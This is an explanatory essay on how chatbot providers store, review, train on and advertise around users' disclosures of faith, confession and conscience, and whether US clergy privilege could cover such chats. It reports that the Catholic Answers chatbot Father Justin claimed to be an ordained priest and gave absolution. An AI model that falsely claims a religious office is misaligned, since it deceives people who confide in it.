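# Protecting Disclosures of Faith, Confession and Conscience in Conversations with AI Systems

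## What do people tell AI systems about faith and conscience?

AI chatbots are computer programs that answer typed or spoken questions in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the American company OpenAI. People mostly use chatbots to look things up and do office work, but many also tell them what they believe, what they doubt and what they have done wrong. The provider, the company or body that runs the system, usually stores a record of each conversation, called a chat log. Providers reuse these logs for training, evaluation and safety monitoring. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it that shape its answers. Evaluation tests how a model behaves or studies how people use it. Safety monitoring checks conversations, by machine or by human reader, for danger, crime or breaches of the provider's rules. Legislators and churches have rules for what a person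 tells a priest, and European law has rules for records of belief. Most of these rules are older than chatbots, and it is unclear how well they fit them.

Three invented messages show the range of what is at stake.

A woman writes to an AI system, "I converted in the spring and my family can't find out. How do I fast next month without my mother noticing?"

A man writes: "Years ago I stole money from the shop where I worked, and they fired somebody else for it. I've never told anyone. Does God forgive that?"

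A soldier writes: "I'm not religious. We have an order for tomorrow that I think is wrong. Am I a coward if I refuse?"

The woman never names her faith, but a reader who has the date of the message and a calendar of religious fasts could probably guess it. Working out an unstated fact about a person from other things they wrote is called inference. The man has admitted to a crime and to wronging a third person. The soldier has no religion, but his message is still a disclosure of conscience, which is a statement of what a person holds morally binding or feels guilty about, whether or not it is religious.

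### The services

All three might write to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. These chatbots have no religious role, so their designers must decide when an answer should touch on religion. In May 2026, a group with members from Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities put 150 questions on topics such as grief, marriage and addiction to 27 models, and asked 1,125 US adults where they would expect religion to come up. According to Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026), the researchers want models to recognise when religious resources fit the situation without assuming that the user wants them. That seems sensible, but it reduces the user's privacy, because a chatbot that does it well must form some view of whether the user is a believer.

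Prayer and scripture apps have a narrower focus. One app, Text with Jesus, lets people put questions to Jesus, Mary, Joseph and most of the apostles. AFP's *Virtual Jesus?* (2025) reported that it had thousands of paying subscribers. The developer learns something about these people from their subscriptions, before they send any messages.

Religious bodies also run their own chatbots. Justin Lester, a Baptist pastor in Vallejo, California, built one in 2024 that draws on his sermons to produce material for small groups and lets other church leaders build lessons from them, Richter reported. It is a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a customer adapts with instructions and files. A parishioner who uses such a tool may think of it as the church's, but the conversation runs on OpenAI's system.

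### How many people do this

The available figures don't quite measure what people tell AI systems about faith and conscience. The closest is from Barna, an American firm that polls on religion, which found that about a third of practising Christians in the United States had turned to AI for spiritual guidance or Bible-related questions in the past month. Barna surveyed 1,514 adults online in November 2025. Practising Christians were only part of that sample, so the uncertainty in their results is larger than the two points Barna gives for the whole survey. The question also combines requests to explain a verse with requests for guidance. Faith questions ranked near the bottom of the list of things practising Christians do with AI.

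More people trust AI with spiritual matters than use it for them. Barna's *AI is Becoming a Spiritual Authority, Even Among Practicing Christians* (2026), which draws on the same survey, reports that 48% of practising Christians would trust AI with their spiritual growth. It also reports that 30% of all adults, and 44% of Millennials, agreed that AI's spiritual advice is as trustworthy as a pastor's. Yet 83% of practising Christians worried about AI misinterpreting scripture. Barna's partner in this research, Gloo, sells technology to churches, but that hardly explains why respondents expressed both trust and worry.

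Surveys of the whole population suggest that relatively few people confide in chatbots. In a February 2026 survey, about half of US adults (49%) used chatbots (Pew Research Center, *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily*, 2026), and one in ten used them for emotional support, the survey's closest category to confiding (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). In an earlier Pew survey of some 5,000 Americans, 73% wanted AI kept out of religious advice altogether (Church Times, *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul*, 2025). DeRose (2026) describes those who do turn to AI for such advice as "a small but devoted group" in *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons*.

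OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT receives more than 70 million requests about religion a week, a small share of its total. The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) lists 22 million on studying religious texts, 16 million on practices and holidays, and about as many on beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The woman's question about fasting would probably fall under practices, the man's under beliefs. These figures count requests rather than people, and one anxious user can send dozens in a night. Over the year to September 2026, about 45% of the requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. The remaining 14% or so covers every other faith and requests that belong to none. In *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, Tejeda y Moreno (2026) asked how OpenAI recognises and counts requests from minority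 faiths such as modern Paganism.

To produce those percentages, OpenAI had to sort its users' requests by religion. It published only totals, which are too large to expose anyone, but it still used religious conversations for evaluation on a very large scale.

### Two experiments with a confessor

Catholic Answers, a San Diego-based network that explains and defends Catholic teaching, launched a chatbot called Father Justin in April 2024 to answer questions about Catholicism. It appeared as a 3D character in priest's clothes. Father Justin was soon claiming to be an ordained priest, describing its ordination in Rome as a moving experience, and giving absolution to people who confessed.

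In *Can AI Robots Offer Advice That Heals Souls?*, Mattingly describes a confession to Father Justin, an AI character from Catholic Answers. The penitent confessed a sin prepared for the occasion, anger "about the deployment of AI chatbots in inappropriate places". Father Justin offered some biblical advice on anger, set a penance of three Our Fathers and said, "And now, I absolve you of your sins". In Catholic teaching only a priest can absolve, so the words had no sacramental effect. Protests came quickly, and within two days of the launch Catholic Answers had made the character a layman.

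That corrected the theology but made no difference to the secrecy of what people had confessed in the meantime. The seal of confession, a priest's duty under church law never to reveal what a penitent confesses, applies to a sacrament, and no sacrament or priest was involved here. The seal therefore did not protect a user who confessed in earnest, someone like the man with the theft, even though the exchange used the words of the rite.

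The organisers of the other experiment took more care. In the late summer and autumn of 2024, St Peter's Chapel in Lucerne, Switzerland, housed an installation called *Deus in Machina*, which the Catholic parish had built with the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts. Visitors sat in a confessional booth and talked with an animated face of Jesus on a screen behind the lattice, in any of about 100 languages. Marco Schmid, the theologian in charge, said the parish did not mean to imitate confession. Visitors were first warned not to disclose personal information, and had to accept that they used the service at their own risk.

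The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that the project team had transcribed about 900 conversations anonymously and reviewed what people had discussed. Visitors had talked about love, loneliness, war, the afterlife and whether God exists. Some raised sexual abuse in the Church or its position on homosexuality.

This was responsible work compared with Father Justin, because visitors knew they were talking to a machine and had been warned not to share personal information. But the warning left visitors to protect themselves in a confessional, where people are meant to speak freely. It also relied on them knowing what counts as personal, which most would take to mean names and addresses. None of the three invented messages contains a name, so the woman, the man and the soldier could each have followed the warning as they understood it and still have left a secret in the transcripts.

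### Why people confide in machines

*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) reports that religious chatbots have drawn millions of users, some of whom confess moral failings to them. The paper takes this from press reports, so it is better evidence that the practice exists than of its size. The reasons people give are better documented. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) analysed public Reddit discussions in communities devoted to AI, mental health and religion, and found four recurring attractions: the chatbot is always available, it feels anonymous, it does not judge, and talking to it does not burden another person. Because the study was a qualitative reading of posts, it provides very little evidence of how common each reason is, and Huang et al. warn that people who post on Reddit may not resemble other users.

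Most of these reasons involve shame. *U.S. Catholic*, a magazine, asked its readers whether they would feel comfortable telling a chatbot something they would not tell a priest, pastor or mentor. *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (Hunter, 2026) reports that 16% agreed and 72% disagreed. Readers chose whether to answer, so the results describe only the magazine's more engaged readers. Still, about one in six would be comfortable doing this even though they have a parish and a priest within reach. In the same article, a 17-year-old who helps lead a parish youth group says that "a chatbot never appears irritable." A chatbot is also available at night, when someone cannot sleep because they are wondering whether God exists.

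Everyone the convert could ask might tell someone else. The nearest evidence concerns advice on health and relationships rather than faith. Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, surveyed people online in August and September 2026 about using chatbots for such advice. After discarding poor or suspect responses, they kept 73, 60 of them from LGBTQ+ people. Some respondents turned to a chatbot because they had no supportive people around them or wanted a private confidant. Others avoided chatbots because they worried about what would happen to sensitive data. On average, LGBTQ+ respondents were about 8.5 percentage points less likely than the rest to have used a chatbot in the situations described, but this estimate is imprecise because the comparison group had only 13 people.

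So privacy draws some people in and keeps others out, and I suspect the two groups have different listeners in mind.

The woman can tell a chatbot about her conversion without her mother finding out, but she is also telling the provider, whose staff and software she is not thinking about when she types. She feels anonymous because no one she knows is in the conversation.

### What chaplains say is missing

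Chaplains do this kind of listening for a living, often outside any church and for people of no faith. For *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care*, Wester, Cox and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 chaplains from universities in Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden. Each chaplain then built four chatbots with OpenAI's tool for custom GPTs. One was for any student they might meet, and the others were for three fictional students, one facing a change of identity, one a bereavement and one a question of faith. The researchers interviewed the chaplains again after they had tried out their chatbots.

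A few were cautiously hopeful, but most focused on what the chatbots could not do. The researchers grouped their comments under four words. *Listening* covered comments that the chatbots gave no sense that anyone was hearing the student, and *connecting* covered comments that they offered no physical or emotional belonging. *Carrying* referred to the way a chaplain takes on some responsibility for what a student has said and stays near while the student recovers, which they said a chatbot cannot do. *Wanting* covered the style of the replies, which they said came too fast, ran too long and asked too many curious questions.

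The 18 participants were judging a possible rival to their own work, using invented students, so the study cannot show how a real student would have fared. Two of their complaints still matter for privacy. First, a chatbot that keeps asking questions draws out more than the person came to say, and every answer goes into the chat log. Second, a chaplain is personally responsible for a secret, whereas a secret told to a chatbot is stored in a company's records, and it takes some work to find out who is responsible for them.

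### Privilege, confidentiality and data protection

People tend to use "confidential" for three separate kinds of legal protection. These bind different people at different times, and a conversation can have one without the others.

A privilege is a rule of evidence that allows someone to keep a communication out of legal proceedings even when it is relevant and true. Clergy privilege covers certain confidential communications with clergy. It binds the court, and through the court whoever is seeking the evidence, and it applies only when someone demands testimony or documents. If the man had told a priest about the theft and a prosecutor had later called the priest as a witness, the privilege might have let the priest stay silent. It would not have stopped the priest from repeating the story in private conversation.

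Confidentiality is a duty not to pass information on, and it binds a person from the moment they receive the secret. The duty may come from a profession, a contract or the rules of a church. A court can usually override it. A bank, for example, owes its customers secrecy but must hand over records when a judge orders it to. The seal of confession is the strictest duty of this kind, since church law allows the priest no exceptions, but a state court does not apply church law. Without a legal privilege, a priest ordered to disclose a confession must choose between breaking the seal and being punished for contempt. A chatbot provider is not bound by the seal, and much of the secrecy it owes its users comes from terms and privacy policies that it wrote itself.

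Data protection law applies whether or not the speaker and listener have a special relationship. In the European Union it binds any organisation that decides why and how to handle personal data, along with the firms that handle the data for it, from collection until deletion. Data revealing religious or philosophical belief belong to a special category, which organisations may not process unless an exception applies. Data protection law is the only one of the three that directly covers training use, evaluation use and safety monitoring, all of which can happen without a court case or a leak. Its protection can be overridden in court, however, because organisations may process even special-category data where a legal claim requires it. It also does not apply within the home, so it would not cover the convert's mother picking up her daughter's phone and reading the question about fasting.

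## Who can read a conversation after it is sent, and for what?

The provider has the convert's question about fasting as soon as she presses send. If she uses ChatGPT on a free personal account in the United States, OpenAI collects the text of her message along with her name, contact details, internet address, time zone, type of device and the date and time, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). The date of a question about fasting hints at her religion, and her rough location narrows it further.

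The message stays in her account until she deletes it, even if she archives the chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. If she had used a temporary chat, which stays out of her history, OpenAI could still have kept a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

### Safety checks and human readers

Software usually checks a message before any person sees it. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its platforms to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. Providers typically monitor content with classifiers, programs that score a text for categories such as fraud or self-harm. The question about fasting would probably score low, but a classifier that looks for eating disorders might well flag a message from a young woman who wants to stop eating without her mother noticing.

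If a flag leads OpenAI to ban content or an account for breaking its rules, OpenAI may keep the data even after the user deletes it, and it gives no end date for keeping it. Teenagers and their parents can also choose to link their accounts, and the parent then receives an alert if OpenAI detects a serious safety concern. If the convert were 17 and had a linked account, a mistaken flag could alert the parent she was hiding from.

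People read some chats too. OpenAI says a limited number of its staff and contractors may open a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last reason. OpenAI logs each access and requires privacy training for those with access, which should deter people from reading chats out of curiosity, but it also asks users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want anyone to review.

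*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that Google gives its users much the same advice. It resembles the warning at the confessional in Lucerne and has the same weakness, because the convert can't follow it and still ask her question.

At Meta, which runs the chatbot Meta AI, human review can serve both product improvement and safety, according to the company's *Privacy Policy* (2025). In a press investigation cited by King and colleagues, contract workers who reviewed Meta AI transcripts told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users. The reporters identified at least one person from chats the workers showed them.

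Employers and universities may also be able to read conversations. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may be able to open its users' chats. OpenAI doesn't train on those chats by default, so a worker who asks a private religious question on the company account keeps it out of training but may expose it to their employer. The convert would be worse off with such an account, because she fears people she knows more than she fears engineers.

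### Training

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), the company may train its models on what individuals type unless they opt out. It first takes steps to reduce the personal information in the data. Users can opt out in the settings or through a privacy portal, but the choice applies only to new conversations. If the convert opts out in May, her questions from April may already be in a training set.

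King and colleagues at Stanford University compared this arrangement with those of other American developers. They chose Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each company, they started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to other documents. They also opened new accounts and collected the policies linked from the sign-up pages, chat windows and settings. They coded the resulting 28 documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law, and a second member of the team checked each person's coding.

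The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception, training only on chats from users who had opted in, but it announced a change in August 2025, before the study came out. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot. Four of the six companies also appeared to train on children's chats.

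Privacy policies record what companies permit themselves to do, and many key sentences contain the word "may". King and colleagues read "may" as "does" unless a company expressly denied the practice. That is sensible for someone deciding what to type, but it could overstate how much of the data companies actually use. This assumption doesn't affect the study's other main finding, that secondary pages nearly always described practices missing from the main policy. The researchers needed at least six documents to follow OpenAI's rules alone, so an ordinary user is unlikely to have a full picture.

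Users also tend to leave defaults alone. OpenAI labels its training switch "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues criticise as an attempt to make people feel guilty about refusing. Many users may not know that they can opt out. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users for *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, and most were unaware of the option. The sample was small, and awareness may have improved since then, as ChatGPT was still new at the time.

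The table sets out the main terms for personal accounts. The Google and Anthropic rows describe their terms in 2025.

| Provider | Training on chats | Ordinary retention | Longer retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2026) | On by default, with an opt-out for new chats | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Banned content or accounts, legal duties, and chats it has already separated from the account |
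| Meta (December 2025) | On, with no clear opt-out | No fixed period; Meta decides case by case | An extended period for some legal and safety reasons |
| Google (2025) | On by default | 18 months, which the user can change to three or 36 | Three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Anthropic (from September 2025) | On unless the user declines | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off | Some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks |

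Sources describe Google's opt-out less consistently than the table suggests. King and colleagues list one in their comparison but write elsewhere in the paper that Google offers no clear way to opt out. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025), an opinion article, says users can opt out but lose some personalisation if they do.

At Anthropic, a user's choice about training also determines how long their conversations are kept. If they allow training, or don't notice the question, the retention period is about 60 times as long as if they decline.

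Of the six, only Microsoft stated that it removes sensitive personal data, along with names and contact details, before it trains on chats. Filtering only for the names of religions would do little to protect the convert, because her message contains none. King and colleagues make a similar point about health: a chat can expose more than a diagnosis, because people explain how they came to have the illness.

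### Evaluation, and chats that become public

Opting out of training does not necessarily stop a company from using chats for evaluation. OpenAI's opt-out covers training, but the company separately allows itself to remove identifying details from chats and use them for research and to analyse how people use its services. The count of religious requests described earlier is an example of this second kind of use, and it could have included the woman's question in the total for her faith.

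A provider can also replay old chats to a new model. An engineer cuts off a stored conversation before the chatbot's last reply, has the new model write that reply, and compares the two versions. Developers have good reason to test this way, because real people ask about things that test-writers would not think of, such as a woman's secret fast in a family of another faith. But a replay needs her actual words, whereas a usage study needs only counts, and if the new reply is bad, someone has reason to read the whole exchange.

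Reading chats in bulk has also become cheap. Garimella, a researcher who collects ChatGPT histories that users donate, spent less than ten dollars to have another AI model sort more than 12,000 of the notes ChatGPT had stored about these users, checking for health, religion, money and other private matters. Garimella cautions in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that the results need manual checking. Still, users can no longer take much comfort in the old practical limit on surveillance, that nobody has time to read everything.

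Outsiders evaluate models on published collections of real chats. ShareGPT52K, one of the best known, holds 50,496 ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to March 2023. Users had shared these chats through a browser extension, but Zhang and colleagues note that they may not have expected the extension's website to show them to the public. Zhang and colleagues used a tool that detected personal information in about 30,000 of the conversations. They then read 200 conversations closely and found that people had disclosed details about others as well as themselves, and that some had revealed more and more as ChatGPT asked for it.

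Other developers have used the same collection to adjust their own models. So a conversation someone shared to show a friend can end up in the training data of a company the person has never heard of, and opting out at OpenAI will not remove it.

In 2025 ChatGPT users discovered that conversations they had shared were appearing in Google results. King and colleagues report that OpenAI had opened these chats to search engines and dropped the feature after a public backlash. They found that Amazon also opened shared Nova chats to search engines, though it removed the user's name. Removing the name may not protect someone who describes a town, a parish and a quarrel with its priest, because people who know them could recognize them from those details.

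### Memory

ChatGPT also stores short notes about its users and draws on them in later chats, a feature OpenAI calls memory. This is one of the few places where a provider has set a rule specifically for sensitive subjects. In 2024 OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information unless the user explicitly asked, and it has since said that it trains ChatGPT to behave this way. Both times it gave health as the example. Religion seems to belong in the same category, but users can only assume that it does.

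The rule is also a tendency instilled by training, which does not always work. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* acknowledges that sensitive information can appear in memory if a user shares it. Garimella gives some idea of how often this happens. Of 12,112 notes from 766 users, only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Most notes were harmless preferences or facts about work, but 84, from 46 people, concerned highly sensitive matters such as trauma, immigration status or a mental-health crisis. Garimella grouped religion with other protected characteristics and gave no separate figure for it.

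More than one in four of these users also had notes that identified someone else. This matters for confessions, which usually involve other people. If the man who stole from the shop named the colleague who lost the job, ChatGPT might store that name too, and the colleague would have no way of knowing.

The convert's case shows how hard the rule is to apply. "User is fasting next month" suggests a religion, but it also looks like a dietary preference, and OpenAI says ChatGPT may use dietary preferences to refine a restaurant search. ChatGPT can pass such details to an outside search company in a query. The convert's mother might also borrow the laptop, ask for dinner ideas, and get an answer that takes the fast into account.

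A temporary chat avoids this because it does not create or update memories. Turning memory off also helps, although OpenAI may still use some context from a person's chats in rare, high-risk situations.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheaper paid plan, Go. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses ads based partly on the current conversation and, if the user has turned on personalisation, on past chats and memory. Advertisers receive total views and clicks but do not see the chats.

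OpenAI keeps ads away from sensitive topics, and the same page gives personal health, mental health and politics as examples. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) adds grief, loneliness, relationship distress and disputes over identity. Religion appears there only in a rule about the ads themselves, which may not refer to it as a sensitive social issue. So the woman's message might be free of ads because of the trouble with her family. If she asked the next day what time the fast ended, none of the listed categories would clearly rule out an ad.

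These rules also change quickly. Search Engine Journal reported that in April 2026 OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default in conversations where users seek medical, legal or financial advice, but still kept them out of sensitive ones.

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI to choose the posts and ads they see, but it does name religion as a limit. Meta (2025) said that it does not use conversations about religious views or philosophical beliefs, among other topics, to show ads. Including philosophical beliefs is welcome because it could cover a conscientious objector like the soldier as well as a believer. According to MacRumors (2025), the change does not apply in the EU or the UK, and users elsewhere can opt out only by avoiding Meta's AI. Gizmodo reported that 36 privacy, consumer and civil rights groups had asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate.

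The exclusion has two gaps. It covers only ads, while the change also covers recommendations of posts and groups. Meta's example is a chat about hiking that leads to suggestions of hiking groups and friends' posts about trails. Its privacy policy allows it to use what it calls "information with special protections" to personalise content, but not ads. An Instagram feed full of posts about the convert's new faith could reveal her conversion as surely as an ad could.

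The other gap is that Meta has to recognise a conversation as religious before it can exclude it. Meta could mistake a question about fasting that names no faith for an interest in food. Better detection would close this gap, but only by using software to infer what users believe.

OpenAI has made a broader promise about inference, at least in the United States, saying it does not process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about its users. Because the promise is limited to that purpose, ChatGPT could store a note about fasting to give better answers without breaking it, even though the note would reveal a religion to anyone who read it. The promise also follows the wording of an exemption in California's privacy law, which Meta's *United States Regional Privacy Notice* (2025) sets out. A company that handles sensitive data without that purpose need not offer Californians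 a link to limit its use.

### Church tools and prayer apps

All this changes if the woman types into something other than ChatGPT itself. But a church's custom GPT, like the one Justin Lester built, runs inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI's ordinary terms, including those on training, apply to a parishioner who uses it from a personal account, whatever the pastor intends.

A separate prayer app may use a provider's model through an API, a connection that lets one company's software call on another's. If the model is OpenAI's, the company does not train on those messages by default, which is better than what the same person would get from ChatGPT. But OpenAI handles these messages under its agreement with the app's developer, not under its privacy policy, so the user depends on what the developer chooses to store, read or sell. A small developer might be more careful with prayers than a large AI company,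 or much less so, and an app's religious branding is no evidence either way.

### Deletion

If the convert gets scared and deletes the chat, it disappears from her account at once. OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it needs the chat for security or legal reasons or has already separated it from her account. A court can also block deletion, as one did in 2025, when it ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats because of a lawsuit brought by *The New York Times*.

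ChatGPT stores saved memories separately from chats, so the woman would have to delete both the conversation and any memory saved from it. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT refer to the subject less and leaves the source in place. She would also have to separately delete any files she had saved to her account's library.

A chat that has been separated from an account can still identify the person who wrote it. Garimella studied 577 people who had at least three stored notes and estimated that 83% were at medium risk of being identified from the notes alone, and 2.3% at high risk. These figures are a model's estimates, not counts of people who were actually identified. But a few ordinary facts, such as a city, an employer and a spouse's first name, can be enough to identify someone, and conversations about faith tend to mention family and places often.

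Deleting a conversation also does not undo any training a provider has already done with it. King and colleagues note that the effect of any one message is usually tiny and practically impossible to isolate. But models sometimes memorise passages of their training data and reproduce them. According to Psychiatric Times, deleting a chat with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, keeps it out of future training. The convert would do best to delete her question on the day she asks it.

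## Does clergy privilege cover what someone tells a chatbot?

Suppose the man who stole from the shop never deletes his message, and the colleague who lost the job later sues him and demands his chat logs. American legislators wrote clergy privilege for secrets like his, but it almost certainly would not protect what he typed to ChatGPT. It might protect the same words typed to a chatbot that a church had appointed to hear them, but only if a court accepts that a machine can be clergy.

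### Where the privilege comes from

The first known American case also involved stolen goods. In 1813 a New York grand jury indicted Daniel Phillips, a Catholic, for receiving them. Phillips had confessed to his priest, Anthony Kohlmann, who refused to testify when the state subpoenaed him. As Sack (2002) recounts in *Cox v. Miller*, a federal appeals court opinion, the judges thought Kohlmann would break his oath to the Church if he told the truth and his oath to the court if he lied. They let him stay silent, relying more on the guarantee of religious freedom in New York's constitution than on the common law, the judge-made law inherited from England.

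Four years later, another New York court refused the same protection to a murder suspect who had confessed to a Protestant minister, because his religion did not require confession as a sacrament. The legislature removed that distinction in 1828 with a statute covering ministers and priests of every denomination. Other states borrowed from it, and by 2017 all fifty had a statute (Bartholomew, *Exorcising the Clergy Privilege*, 2017). Nearly all of them had also extended protection beyond confessions to other spiritual conversations.

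In England, by contrast, most lawyers think that no clergy privilege survived the Reformation, although the courts had respected the confessional before it. In 1881 Sir George Jessel, one of England's most senior judges, said that the law did not protect what people told a priest in the confessional. Some earlier judges had disliked that result. One said in 1828 that he would never compel a clergyman to reveal a prisoner's words, though he would accept the evidence if the clergyman offered it. Parliament has never settled the point, and law reform bodies have opposed extending the privilege that covers legal advice. Since English law probably does not protect what someone tells a priest, a user could hardly claim privilege for what he tells a chatbot.

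### The privilege and the seal

In most American states the privilege belongs to the person who confessed. Bartholomew counted six exceptions. In 1996 a Virginia court held that only the minister holds the privilege there. Whoever holds the privilege can waive it, and the minister then has to testify.

In the Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Kane* (1983), a defendant waived the privilege and called the priest as a witness. The priest refused to reveal what he had heard, and the court held him in contempt. Colombo (1998) argues in *Forgive Us Our Sins* that the judges read the statute correctly, and that the statute was therefore inadequate for clergy whose religion forbids them to speak.

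Neither priest nor penitent can waive the seal of confession because it belongs to the sacrament, John Paul Kimes, a canon lawyer at Notre Dame, says in *Confession must include desire for reconciliation for clergy-penitent privilege, Arizona court says* (Gutiérrez, 2026). A priest who breaks it risks excommunication. In most states, however, people can forfeit the legal privilege by failing to object in time, failing to take reasonable precautions or telling somebody else what they confessed.

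The seal of confession covers far fewer conversations than clergy privilege. Kimes said that spiritual direction, in which a Catholic talks regularly with a guide about prayer and conduct, falls outside the seal, though the person might expect some confidentiality. An American court might protect such a conversation.

It can even be unclear whether a conversation was a sacramental confession. Bartholomew describes a priest, Father Towle, who heard a man confess to a murder for which two other men were in prison. After struggling for years over whether to speak, he and his archdiocese concluded that the conversation had been a "heart-to-heart" rather than a sacramental confession, and he disclosed it. A federal court declined to second-guess them. The theft raises a smaller version of his problem, since an innocent colleague suffered for it.

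### What the person claiming it must prove

Statutes vary, but Bartholomew finds that most require a confidential communication with a spiritual purpose, made to a cleric acting in that role. The person claiming the privilege has to prove each element. Once they do, the protection is absolute, so a judge cannot set it aside even when the evidence is badly needed.

New York judges mostly ask whether the person spoke in confidence and to obtain spiritual guidance, so talking to clergy is not enough by itself. The New York State Unified Court System's *Confidential Communication to Clergy Privileged* gives examples of conversations that fail this test, including one in which a man asked a rabbi to help him find a lawyer and get a favourable plea bargain.

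The Arizona Supreme Court first set out its own standards for clergy privilege in 2026, in a case that its *Minutes No. 9151* (2025) describe as one of first impression. Mario Rodriguez-Ramirez, the founder of a church in Phoenix, was charged with sexually abusing the thirteen-year-old niece of his co-pastor, Jose Padron. The two men met in private to discuss the allegations, and Padron secretly recorded Rodriguez-Ramirez making admissions. Rodriguez-Ramirez claimed the privilege to keep the recording out of his trial. The trial judge rejected the claim, but an appeals court accepted it.

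On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the trial judge. The opinion in *Rodriguez-Ramirez v. State of Arizona* (Beene, 2026) starts with whether there was a confession at all, because Arizona's clergy statute protects only a "confession", while its privileges for spouses and lawyers protect any communication. Beene used the definition from a ruling on child-abuse reporting that the court had issued two weeks earlier, under which people confess when they privately admit a crime, sin or fault to a cleric because they want absolution.

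He then defined absolution by its function. The person need not follow any rite, as long as they seek spiritual absolution, consolation or guidance. A stricter definition would have favoured faiths that practise formal absolution, and the federal and state constitutions forbid favouring some faiths over others.

If there was a confession, the privilege has three more requirements. The listener must be clergy under the church's own rules, though not necessarily ordained. The speaker must reasonably believe that the cleric is acting in a professional capacity. The confession must fit the church's rules, customs or practices. Rodriguez-Ramirez's claim failed earlier, because there was no confession. The trial judge had found that he and Padron talked mainly about his reputation, the running of the church and whether he should flee. They ended with a prayer, but the justices held that a prayer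 does not turn such a conversation into a confession.

Even if the convert and the soldier had gone to clergy instead of a chatbot, their protection would depend partly on the wording of the statute. The convert's question about fasting is not a confession of crime, sin or fault, so Arizona's statute would probably not protect it. New York's statute covers a "confession or confidence", so she could claim its protection if she had asked a member of the clergy for guidance. The soldier could ask a chaplain whether refusing an order makes him a coward, but since he is not religious, a court might doubt that he wanted spiritual guidance.

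### How often claims succeed

Claims of clergy privilege usually fail. Bartholomew reviewed more than 700 decisions and found 324 written opinions, through December 2016, that directly decided whether the privilege applied. Courts rejected about two-thirds of the claims, and the success rate fell to 26% for 2000 to 2016. Courts rejected 75% of claims in criminal cases and 55% in civil cases.

She attributes much of this decline to clergy, who often want to testify, especially about violent crime, and whose account of the conversation judges tend to accept. In an Iowa case, a pastor prayed with an old friend who had admitted to sexual abuse and led him to accept Christ. The pastor then testified that he had not been acting as a pastor, and the court agreed. In Michigan, two Baptist ministers each met in his office with a man who admitted to a sexual crime. One minister testified that Baptist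 doctrine made the conversation confidential, and the court upheld the privilege. The other testified that, because his conversation involved abuse, the doctrine did not make it confidential, and the court admitted his testimony.

These figures cover contested claims, so they don't exactly measure how well the privilege keeps secrets. A prosecutor who expects to lose the argument may never call the priest, and then there is no opinion to count. The review also leaves out the past decade. Still, Bartholomew makes a good case that courts give less protection than the statutes provide for, and she would replace the absolute privilege with a qualified one.

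Judges rely most on the listener to explain in what capacity he or she was listening, and a chatbot could not give that evidence. The judge would have the church's rules, the terms of use and the chat log. Reading the log to decide whether the privilege covers it would partly defeat the privilege's purpose, which is why Arizona courts ordinarily may not examine a communication's contents for this purpose. The judge in Rodriguez-Ramirez could do so only because both sides had submitted the transcript.

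### The theft confession typed to a general chatbot

The purpose of the man's message supports a claim of privilege. He admits a theft and a wrong done to someone else, and asks whether God forgives what he did. That is closer to a request for absolution than anything the trial judge found in the Phoenix recording.

A confession to ChatGPT fails almost every other requirement. ChatGPT holds no office in any church, so there is no cleric, no professional capacity and no religious practice for the confession to follow. In Arizona it would also fail at the first step, because Beene's definition of a confession requires a member of the clergy to hear it. An earlier Arizona defendant, Korri Lee Waters, lost because the trial judge found that the person she had confided in was not a "clergyman". The appeals court denied her relief in *Waters v. O'Connor* (Norris, 2004).

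Under Uniform Rule 505 (reprinted in the Christian Legal Society's *Clergy Communications & Counseling*), a model that several states have followed, a cleric includes an individual whom the speaker reasonably believes to be one. Nobody could reasonably believe that of ChatGPT. Someone who confessed to Father Justin in its first days, believing that a real priest was typing the replies, would have a better argument, though not every court would accept it. In Illinois, a boy in juvenile detention assumed that a Pentecostal chaplain would keep his secret, but the court held that his perception did not settle the matter because the chaplain's denomination had no practice of penitential confession.

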